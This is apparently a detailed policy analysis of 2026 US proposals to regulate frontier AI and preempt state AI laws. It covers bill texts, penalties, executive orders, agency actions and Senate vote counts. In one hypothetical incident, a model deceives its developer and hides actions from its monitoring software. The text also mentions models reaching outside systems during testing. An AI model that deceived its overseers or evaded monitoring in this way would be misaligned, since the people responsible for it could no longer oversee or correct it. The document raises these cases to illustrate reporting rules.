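| FRONTIER Act (July) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Model and incident reports; frameworks and audits for larger firms; licensed assessors for the largest | Federal and participating state attorneys general; up to $1 million per violation per day | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | General laws; rules for users and deployers; protection of minors; a state's own use of AI | No end date |
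| Senate draft (September) | Developers of the most advanced models | Duty of care against catastrophic risks | Government power to block a release; penalties unknown | State AI laws, extent unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Trahan's revision (19 November) | As in July, if unchanged | As in July, if unchanged | As in July, if unchanged | None that are stronger | Stronger state laws | No block on stronger laws |
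| SAFE AI Act outline (19 November) | Frontier developers; threshold not announced | Safety frameworks, incident reports, transparency, outside checks | Civil penalties, amount not announced; emergency power to stop a model | None that are stronger | Stronger state laws | No block on stronger laws |

### Which companies each text covers

The June draft set its main threshold at $500 million in gross revenue for the previous calendar year, Mollenkamp reported. SB 53 uses the same figure. The July bill replaced that threshold with a scale based on both spending and revenue.

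The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "frontier developer" as any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and "very large" if they have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

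Two hypothetical companies, both with models trained above the computing threshold, show the difference. A start-up that spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $100 million would escape the June draft's main duties and the heaviest ones in SB 53, but would count as large under the July bill. SB 53 and the June draft would fully cover a company that earns $600 million a year and spends $300 million a year on AI. But that company would spend only $900 million on AI over three years, so the July bill would not require it to publish a safety framework or undergo an audit.

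The July bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though the department would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting them. Such advances let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, which would normally be a reason to lower the computing threshold.

The Senate draft would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), an article based on a Reuters report. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models.

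### What the companies would have to do

The White House asked Congress for parental controls, age checks that protect privacy, and safeguards against sexual exploitation and self-harm. For other AI regulation, it preferred existing regulators and industry-led standards to a new rulemaking body, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. It also recommended "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test products under relaxed rules. National security agencies would get enough technical capacity to evaluate advanced AI systems, but the summary lists no duty for developers to publish safety plans or report incidents.

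The June draft would require a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and how it responds to safety incidents. The framework would also have to cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the audits as semi-annual and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies to be audited.

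The draft would also give the government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a basis in law. CAISI would get $300 million to evaluate frontier models for three years, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that CAISI's director would oversee assessments of AI systems built by America's competitors.

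The July bill is stricter in several ways. Every frontier developer that released a new or substantially changed model would have to publish a report on the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer could leave out trade secrets and security details, but would have to explain the omissions and send the government a full copy. It would also have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. If someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

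Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. Each year an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer would check whether it had followed its framework. Developers would also have to send the department a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. They would have to register with the department, pay a fee and disclose their main owners.

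A yearly audit of this kind shows only whether a company has followed its own plan. For very large developers, the bill adds a check on whether the plan is good enough. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would report to the company and the department at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to tell the assessor how it planned to fix any problems, and the assessor would have seven days to judge whether those fixes were adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the department would receive the company's response and the assessor's opinion of it, and the public would get an edited version of the report. The bill does not directly order the company to carry out every recommendation, but the department's regulations could say when corrective action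 is mandatory.

The assessor accepts a company's precautions if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a real chance of causing a disaster could therefore pass if its expected benefits were large enough, and the result would depend heavily on who estimated them.

The bill would also protect assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, unless their willful misconduct had led to death or serious injury. That might persuade more firms to become assessors, but it also removes a reason to be careful. The bill relies on licensing instead. The department would have to revoke an assessor's license if models the assessor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the company had failed to act.

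Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions", according to Capitol Releases. The safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thought the bill was better than the June draft, but objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had included whistleblower protections.

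The Senate negotiators preferred a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company with a weak safety plan could violate that duty even if it published the plan and followed it, which would be enough to comply with a law that only requires disclosure. The duty's effect would depend on who could enforce it and whether injured people could sue, and the reported terms do not settle either point.

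The senators also disagreed about who should run safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, while the July House bill would give most of that work to private assessors.

### Penalties and the power to stop a model

The July bill keeps the June draft's maximum penalty of $1 million for each day of a violation. A company that withheld an incident report for 30 days could therefore owe up to $30 million, compared with at most $1 million under California law.

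State attorneys general would help enforce both texts. Under the July bill, they could choose to receive companies' reports and then sue for the federal penalties, normally after notifying the US attorney general. California, for example, could sue even if the federal government had not acted. If the US attorney general later sued over the same violations, California's case would stop until the federal one ended.

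The July bill would bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without registering, but it would not require approval for each new model. To register, a developer would only have to file correct information and pay the fee. A company that failed to do so would owe $10,000 a day.

In an emergency, though, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model, including one that a company used only internally, after concluding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first, provisional order could last up to 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary could skip this if the danger was too immediate. The company could request a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide.

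A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. A company could not go to court before the final order, except on constitutional grounds, so it might have to keep a model switched off for weeks before a judge looked at the case. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A willful violation could also bring up to ten years in prison.

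The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would give the government a strong new power and take away any similar power a president might claim under older laws.

*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a separate House bill from the same week that would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The Senate draft would let the government block certain unsafe models before release, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The scope of this power was still under discussion in September.

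### Which state laws would fall

The White House framework would preempt state laws most broadly. It would stop states from regulating AI development, unduly burdening lawful uses of AI, or penalizing developers when other people break the law with their models. The administration argued that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

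SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would almost certainly fall under the ban on regulating development. Colorado's new law is a harder case because it mostly concerns the use of AI. It would survive only if its notices, explanations and human reviews were not an "undue" burden, a term that Congress or the courts would have to define. Even Texas might lose its ban on AI systems designed to encourage self-harm, because the framework protects state laws of "general applicability" and that ban applies specifically to AI.

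The June draft used a narrower test that would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on the use or deployment of AI. State rules on companion bots and commercial chatbots would remain in force, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists California's AB 2013 among the state laws the draft would block. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office objected that it applies to developers of every size and wanted to limit transparency requirements to frontier developers. The draft would also block part of California's SB 942, which requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. A federal standards agency would develop voluntary standards instead. These two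 laws have little to do with catastrophic risk, so the draft would displace state rules well outside the scope of its main safety provisions.

Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but Mollenkamp noted that the draft doesn't distinguish between federalizing and preempting them. Illinois passed its law, SB 315, shortly before the draft appeared, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it "net-negative as written" because its preemption was so sweeping.

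The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers involving outside auditing, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risks. It probably would not affect AB 2013 and SB 942. The bill expressly exempts state laws that protect minors from harmful uses of AI. States could also keep rules for businesses that use AI and general laws on consumer protection, civil rights, privacy, and crime.

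But California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new", because the law was already in force when the sponsors introduced the bill. The sponsors clearly intended the clause to cover SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan explains that the clause is "aimed at" laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The bill also forbids states to "adopt or enforce" the laws it covers, and a ban on enforcement makes most sense if it applies to existing laws. Still, the summary is not part of the bill, and a court would have to decide what "new" means if Congress kept the wording.

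The preemption clause also covers more companies than the federal duties do. It protects every AI developer, however small, from state rules in the three areas. The federal duties start at 10^26 operations, and the duty to publish a framework starts at the large tier. If a smaller developer built a dangerous model with less computing power, a state could not require the developer to disclose the model's catastrophic risks, and the bill would not either. This gap would grow each time the Commerce Department raised a threshold.

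The bill could also override state rules before the federal ones apply. The preemption clause has no starting date, so it would take effect as soon as the bill became law. The Commerce Department would then have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. Very large developers would not need an assessor until a year after the department had licensed one with room for new clients. If the clause covers existing laws, California and New York could lose their reporting rules up to six months before a federal channel replaced them.

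Read literally, the clause leaves other kinds of state law in place. California's protection for employees who report catastrophic risks would probably survive, because it is not a rule about developer disclosure, outside audits or company incident reports. That would partly make up for the omission ARI criticized, but only in states with such laws.

The bill treats certificates and outside assessments as auditing, so a state could not require either before a company released a model. But the clause does not mention a direct ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. It would be strange if a state could forbid a model but not require a report on it. A company would surely argue that a ban obstructed the federal system and was therefore preempted by implication.

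Purser welcomed the July bill's "narrower preemption", which covers fewer subjects than the June draft's. But the June draft's preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress extended it, and states could then have enforced their laws again. The July bill has no sunset clause, so states would not regain control until Congress changed the law.

The reported Senate draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September, so it is impossible to say how many laws it would override.

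### The plans that keep stricter state laws

The 19 November revision would let stronger state laws stand, a considerable change for Trahan, who helped write both House texts that blocked state frontier laws. If the revision keeps the July bill's other provisions, the largest companies would face federal assessors and emergency orders on top of any state requirements. That would remove much of the benefit companies hoped to get from a federal law.

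The SAFE AI Act takes the same approach to the states. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations. It would give the government emergency authority to stop a model that posed a "serious and immediate danger". The announcement includes a promise of due process for companies but no size threshold or penalty amounts.

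Maloy's support shows that a Republican could accept binding duties without preemption. She said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" and that an outside party would check the companies' work. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice from experts and working with the committees that would handle the bill. By 2 December, a month before the old Congress ended, they had released a discussion draft of the full text for comment, according to Targeted News Service, which distributes congressional press releases.

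### One incident under each text

Suppose that on the morning of 1 March 2027, a very large AI developer in San Francisco discovers that its newest model has been deceiving the company during ordinary internal work. The model has hidden some of its actions from the software that monitors it, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Nobody is hurt or in immediate danger. Assume that this counts as a critical safety incident under state and federal law, and that any federal duties are in effect.

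Without a new federal law, the company must report to New York within 72 hours, by 4 March, and to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, by 16 March.

Under the White House framework, both state duties would probably disappear because they regulate AI development. The framework proposes no federal report to replace them, so the company might not have to tell any government about the incident. State fraud and consumer protection laws would still apply if, for example, the company lied to its customers about the incident.

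Under the June draft, the company would have to follow the incident procedure in its published framework, and an auditor could later check whether it did. Trahan's description of the state laws as "federalized" suggests that reporting would become a federal matter. For three years, California could not enforce its own deadline, though its attorney general could help enforce the federal standards.

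Under the July bill, the company would report to the Commerce Department by 4 March. California's attorney general could also get the report by opting in to receive such reports, but the Office of Emergency Services would no longer be entitled to one. New York's separate deadline would no longer apply. If the incident showed that an earlier favorable assessment was no longer valid, the company's licensed assessor would have seven days to send the department a new report. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who could order the company to stop using the model. SB 53 would probably still protect an engineer who had raised the alarm. If a court decided that the bill blocked only state duties created after it passed, the company would still have to report to both states.

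Under the Senate draft, the main issue would be whether a company had designed its model with enough care to prevent a catastrophe. The government might be able to block the model's release. The draft would override state AI laws, possibly including California's reporting rule, but the reported terms do not include a federal deadline.

Trahan's revision would let stronger state laws stand, but California's deadline may not count as stronger. If the revision keeps the 72-hour federal deadline, California's 15 days are more lenient. A company could obey both rules, so under an ordinary federal floor it would report to the Commerce Department and New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. If the final wording protected only laws stricter than the federal one, the company could argue that it no longer had to report to California. California could reply that a report to a second government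 is an extra duty and therefore a stronger protection.

The same question could arise under the SAFE AI Act. Its sponsors promise federal incident reporting and want to let states adopt stronger protections, so the company would report to the federal government and probably to both states. Unlike the July bill, the act would also let California shorten its deadline to 24 hours if it found the federal rule too slow.

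## What can the Trump administration do without Congress?

President Trump can tell federal officials how to use the powers they already have, but he cannot cancel a state law by signing an order. The Constitution ranks three things above state law: itself, treaties, and the laws Congress makes. An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch. In 1952, when President Truman tried to seize the country's steel mills, the Supreme Court held that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution.

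If Congress has given a federal agency power over a subject, the agency's regulations can override state rules much as a statute can. But Congress has given no agency general power over AI, so the administration has to rely on laws about consumer protection, telecommunications and broadband grants.

Trump signed his order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025, nine days after Scalise gave up on the defense bill. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) rightly disputed headlines saying that he had blocked the states from passing such laws. The order gave tasks to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and presented them as a stopgap until Congress set a national standard. It also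 called for the legislative framework that the White House published in March.

### Suing the states

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, created it a day before the deadline, in a memo dated 9 January 2026 (Department of Justice, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*). The order had already drawn opposition from both parties, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

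The federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law, but it has to show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a valid federal law. A conflict with Trump's order is not enough. The order suggests two main grounds, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce and that existing federal regulations preempt them. The preemption argument is weak where no federal regulation covers the same subject, and none covers most of what California and New York require of frontier developers.

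The commerce argument is that California's rules affect how AI companies behave everywhere, because they sell the same models nationwide. Courts strike down state laws that favor local businesses or that burden interstate trade far more than they benefit the state. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs affected. SB 53 would be hard to call protectionist, since it imposes the same duties on developers wherever they are based, and several of the largest are in California.

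Free speech may be a better argument against SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The order told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and both laws require companies to publish safety plans. Courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. But in 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and similar content. A safety plan contains a company's opinions about catastrophic risk as well as facts, so a developer could try the same argument.

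The Justice Department has supported at least two lawsuits, both brought by Elon Musk's company xAI. The first challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, after the department joined the case, xAI agreed not to ask the court to block the act until Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had finished writing detailed rules. In return, the state agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on that request.

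Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court had ruled on xAI's claims or the department's, Broadband Breakfast reports. The administration still got much of what it wanted. The privacy group EPIC, which opposes the order, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But the lawsuit wasn't the only reason for the change. Colorado's legislature had already postponed the act once before Trump signed the order, so it plainly had doubts of its own.

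The second case concerns Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nude images. In August 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). A statement of interest lets the federal government give a court its views without becoming a party.

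The Minnesota filing also shows how little the order's exemptions protect the states. Trump told his advisers not to propose a federal law that would preempt state laws that protect children, regulate data centers or govern the state's own use of AI. Those exemptions apply only to the proposal for Congress, so the order does not stop the Justice Department from challenging such laws in court.

On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute. Until the task force wins a ruling, its main power is to threaten states with an expensive case against the federal government. That threat has not stopped the states in general, which were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump signed the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

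### A list of "onerous" laws and the threat to federal grants

The order gave the commerce secretary until 11 March 2026 to publish a review identifying "onerous" state AI laws, but it did not define "onerous" exactly. The review had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that might unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. The secretary could also name any other law that seemed to conflict with the administration's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

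A law on the list would remain in force, but the department could refer it to the Justice Department's task force, and the state could lose federal broadband money. The FCC would also have 90 days from the list's publication to begin work on a federal disclosure standard.

The money comes from BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz tried to use for the same purpose in 2025. The order directed the Commerce Department to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for the program's "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. This threat is narrower than the one Cantwell saw in Cruz's text, because a state could keep its AI law and still receive its construction money.

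The administration's legal theory is that the department can set terms for the remaining money because it runs the program. But an agency can add a condition to a grant only if Congress has allowed it. The Supreme Court has also said that conditions on grants to states must be clear in advance and related to the program's purpose. The 2021 law that created BEAD is about internet access and does not mention state AI laws.

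The order tries to connect AI laws to broadband by telling the department to explain how a patchwork of such laws threatens BEAD-funded networks and the growth of AI applications that depend on fast internet. The argument is weak for a law like SB 53, because a deadline for reporting safety incidents doesn't make it harder to extend broadband to rural homes.

Opponents can also point to the Senate's rejection of a similar condition in 2025. That is a good political argument but a weaker legal one, because a court would ask what the 2021 law permits, and a Senate vote four years later is poor evidence of that. The order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and federal law may not allow much.

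The administration could extend the threat well beyond broadband. The order directed every federal agency to consider attaching a similar condition to its discretionary grants, which it has some freedom to award or refuse. A state with an unwelcome AI law could qualify by signing an agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. This would work like a moratorium, except that each state would agree to it by contract and Congress would not have to vote. The same legal objection applies to each grant, since a condition on a highway grant, for example, would need some basis in highway law.

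### The FTC's argument about accuracy

The FTC also had until 11 March to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI laws, but it missed the deadline. On 1 July its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek public comment on a proposed policy statement, which was still not final on 29 November.

The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the commission distinguishes an AI system's ordinary mistakes from deliberate distortion. A developer does not violate Section 5 merely because technical limitations cause its chatbot to invent a fact. It might violate Section 5 by designing a system to pursue a hidden goal at the expense of what the user asked for, even if it did so to comply with state law.

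Suppose an employer uses an AI system to rank job applicants, and a state law forbids rankings that disadvantage one racial group. The developer adjusts the system to even out the results but doesn't tell the employer, who believes the ranking reflects only the applicants' merits. On the FTC's theory, the developer has deceived the employer. If the state law required this hidden adjustment, the developer could not obey both laws, and the FTC Act would override the state law by implication.

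However, the developer could tell the employer about the adjustment. Another law firm, Steptoe, reads the FTC's own proposal as allowing a company to comply with both laws by prominently disclosing that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of the accuracy users expect. Federal law would then conflict only with a state law that required companies to keep the adjustment secret or made disclosure impossible.

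The International Center for Law & Economics makes a similar objection. It knows of no relevant state AI law that would prevent a company from also obeying the FTC Act. It also argues that state AI laws do not necessarily frustrate the act's purposes, and that courts have never read the act as leaving no room for state consumer protection law. The center is a research group that is usually skeptical of regulation, so its objection is more telling than those of groups that want the state laws to survive.

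EPIC (2026) also objected, arguing that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws and had failed to show how complying with one deceives anybody. The Open Markets Institute's *FTC Should Protect Consumers. Not Shield AI Companies from State Oversight* describes a filing that disputed that there is a single objective standard of accuracy for AI, because developers' choices about training and design always shape what a model produces. The filing also accused the FTC of using a policy statement to avoid the established rulemaking procedure.

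An agency uses a policy statement to tell companies how it plans to enforce the law, but the statement does not bind the courts. In a 2009 case about drug labels, the Supreme Court refused to defer to an agency's bare opinion that federal law preempted state law. A final FTC statement might make companies nervous about complying with a state law, or give them an argument in court, but a judge would still have to find a real conflict between the state law and federal law before ruling the state law preempted.

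The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) filed comments on the proposal with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia. The group included California, New York and Colorado, so the officials who would have to defend the main state AI laws in court were already working together.

Even if the FTC is right, its theory would not affect many of the laws at stake. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that the Colorado rules the proposal focused on as its main example had already been repealed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish plans and report incidents, which a company can do without changing its model's answers.

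### A disclosure standard from the FCC

The FCC's task is the closest to what those two laws cover. The order told the commission to open a proceeding on "whether to adopt" a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. A valid FCC regulation could replace California's and New York's different reporting deadlines with a single federal one. The commission would not first have to win a lawsuit against each state, though states could sue to overturn the regulation.

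But the FCC regulates communications by radio, television, wire, satellite and cable, and Congress has never clearly given it power over AI models. People use many AI models over the internet, but they also bank over the internet, and that doesn't let the FCC regulate banking. In 2019, a federal appeals court rejected a similar attempt to override state laws. The FCC had decided that it lacked the authority to impose its own "net neutrality" rules, which require internet providers to treat all traffic alike, but it tried to stop states from imposing theirs. The court ruled that the commission could not issue such a blanket ban unless the law gave it the authority to do so.

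The executive order required the FCC only to consider a standard, so the agency could comply fully without adopting one. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year named the order, the White House framework and the FTC's proposed statement as the main attempts to override state AI laws. None of the three has by itself overridden a state law.

### Voluntary promises by AI companies

The administration can ask companies for promises without new legal power. On the first day of his term, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which placed requirements on developers. On 2 June 2026 he brought back government review in a voluntary form, with an order that applies to "covered frontier models" before their release, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the policy, and that Senator Warner welcomed it with some criticism.

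The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, after several AI companies disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

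The text of the accord fills about a page. It calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

- The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that the model does not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
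- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. These measures resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act, but auditors under the accord report to each company's board, not to the government or the public.

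The accord includes no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the signatories and the administration interpreted it differently. Amodei, who has argued for slowing the development of frontier models, called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is consistent with both views because it leaves room for later legislation.

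A company that broke its promises could still face legal action, most likely from the states. On 14 October the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI under their laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, their core allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. OpenAI has defended its protections for young users. A state could bring a similar case against a company that advertised the accord's outside audits but never arranged them.

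Such a case would be harder to win than one under a law that required the audits. The state would generally have to show that the company's statements misled consumers, and a promise to oversee risk through a board committee is vague enough to leave plenty of room for argument. But the White House's framework would leave general consumer protection laws in place, so states could probably still bring such cases even if Congress preempted SB 53. After the election, WilmerHale advised its clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments matched what they told Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

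The law firm also expects the new Democratic majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how companies test models before release. From January, a committee could ask the six companies for the audit reports the accord calls for. It could not fine a company that had none, but it could publicize the failure.

### Executive action after the election

On 5 November, two days after the election, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to lead its work on AI crimes and lawsuits. The task force will absorb the unit that challenges state AI laws, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche had set out the merger in an internal memo dated 13 October, before the Democratic victory.

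The merger's effect on the states is unclear. The old unit's only job was to challenge their laws. The new task force will also pursue foreign governments, criminal gangs and fraudsters who use AI, and it will connect the department to a White House group led by the intelligence director, Jay Clayton. Prosecutors may bring more resources to the challenges against state laws or draw attention away from them. The department has not said how many people the task force will employ or what it will cost.

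The Commerce Department's November rule on chip exports was a larger change in AI policy, but it did not affect state AI laws. Neither step was an obvious attempt to constrain the next Congress.

Congress can pass a law that contradicts an executive order, although Trump could veto it, and a later president can revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. Until January 2029, Trump can keep his order in force without asking Congress, and the Justice Department can keep bringing cases as long as it has the money. It will also face more determined opponents in some states, because the Democrats who won five more attorney general offices in November will be responsible for defending their states' AI laws, including Texas's.

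## Could such a law pass before January, and would it last?

Republicans would need votes from at least seven Senate Democrats to pass a law limiting state AI rules before the old Congress ends, and Democrats have little reason to help them weeks before taking control. If the law passed, Democrats would struggle to repeal it while Trump was president.

### The votes in the outgoing Congress

Republicans hold 218 House seats and Democrats 214. If all 432 members vote and no Democrat supports the bill, Republicans can lose only one of their own, because a second defection would tie the vote at 216 and a tied bill fails. The House normally votes first on the terms of debate, where Republicans face the same margin because the minority party nearly always votes no. Leaders can skip that vote by using a fast procedure called suspension of the rules, but the bill then needs two-thirds of those voting,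 or 288 of 432, including at least 70 Democrats.

The Senate is harder because Republicans have only 53 seats and cloture takes 60 votes. They need seven of the 47 Democrats and allies. The threshold stays at 60 however many senators are present, so an absent Republican has the same effect as one who votes no.

Republicans are also about to lose a Senate seat. Jon Husted of Ohio, whom the governor appointed, must leave on 15 December under state law, according to Raw Story's *Obscure law throws wrench into GOP’s last-ditch push before Dem takeover* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who beat him, could take the seat about two weeks before the other new members take theirs, according to Marietta Times' *Ohio’s US Senator-elect Sherrod Brown could get an early start in Washington* (2026). Republicans would then have 52 votes and need eight Democrats to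 reach 60. They would still need eight if Brown's swearing-in were delayed, because three-fifths of 99 senators rounds up to 60.

On 6 December, 28 days remained before the old Congress ended at noon on 3 January. Only 18 were business days, 14 of them before Christmas. Determined opponents can use up many of these days. The Senate cannot vote on cloture until the second day after leaders ask for it, and opponents can then demand up to 30 more hours of debate. Leaders may have to go through this twice, once to take up a bill and once to pass it.

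### How a must-pass bill or a budget bill changes the count

Preemption would still need 60 Senate votes if it were attached to the defense bill (the NDAA). But far more than seven Senate Democrats usually vote for the NDAA, and some might accept preemption rather than defeat the whole bill.

Democrats could object much earlier, though. The bill's managers usually want both parties' leaders on the relevant committee to agree before adding a provision from outside defense policy. For AI, one of those leaders is Cantwell of the Senate Commerce Committee, who has rejected preemption without a strong federal standard. The managers could overrule her, but that would risk a fight over a bill they want to finish before Christmas. A government funding bill has the same 60-vote threshold and much the same problem.

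A budget reconciliation bill would need no Democratic votes. With 53 seats, Republicans could lose three senators and still pass it with Vice President JD Vance's tie-breaking vote. From 15 December they could lose only two. But both chambers must first adopt a budget resolution that authorizes such a bill, unless they already have an unused one. The Senate can spend up to 50 hours debating the resolution and another 20 on the bill, not counting votes on amendments.

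The Byrd Rule would also keep almost everything out of a budget bill except a condition on federal money, the approach Cruz used in 2025. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, so Republicans would still need Democrats. Although a budget bill is the easiest route in theory, it is therefore probably the least realistic one in four weeks.

### Why Democrats might wait, and why some might not

Democrats do better than Republicans if the talks fail, because the state laws stand and Democrats take over the floor schedule in January. A Democrat who wants both federal duties and strong state laws gains little by giving up the state laws in December.

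Democrats also have a partisan reason to wait. In a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) on 19 November, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, called the time before the 2028 presidential election a "two-year audition" for his party and made AI safety one of its three priorities. A deal in December would let Republicans share the credit for a law that Democrats hope to pass themselves.

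Democrats were divided over strategy well before the election. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between members who wanted to compromise and those who wanted sweeping rules. Representative Ted Lieu of California was already on a House Democratic panel considering which AI policies to take up if the party won a majority. Since then, even Trahan has dropped preemption of stronger state laws from her plan.

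The best argument for a deal is that the new Democratic majority will still need Republican votes in the Senate and, in practice, Trump's signature to impose federal duties. A Democrat who fears an AI catastrophe within two years might accept a modest federal law now rather than wait for a strong one that Trump would veto. Hickenlooper wrote that every day without Senate action brought the country closer to such dangers.

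Many House Democrats wanted Congress to act quickly on AI in September. Jeffries said lawmakers needed to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026), and 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026). But they were not asking for preemption, and they did not yet know they would win the House.

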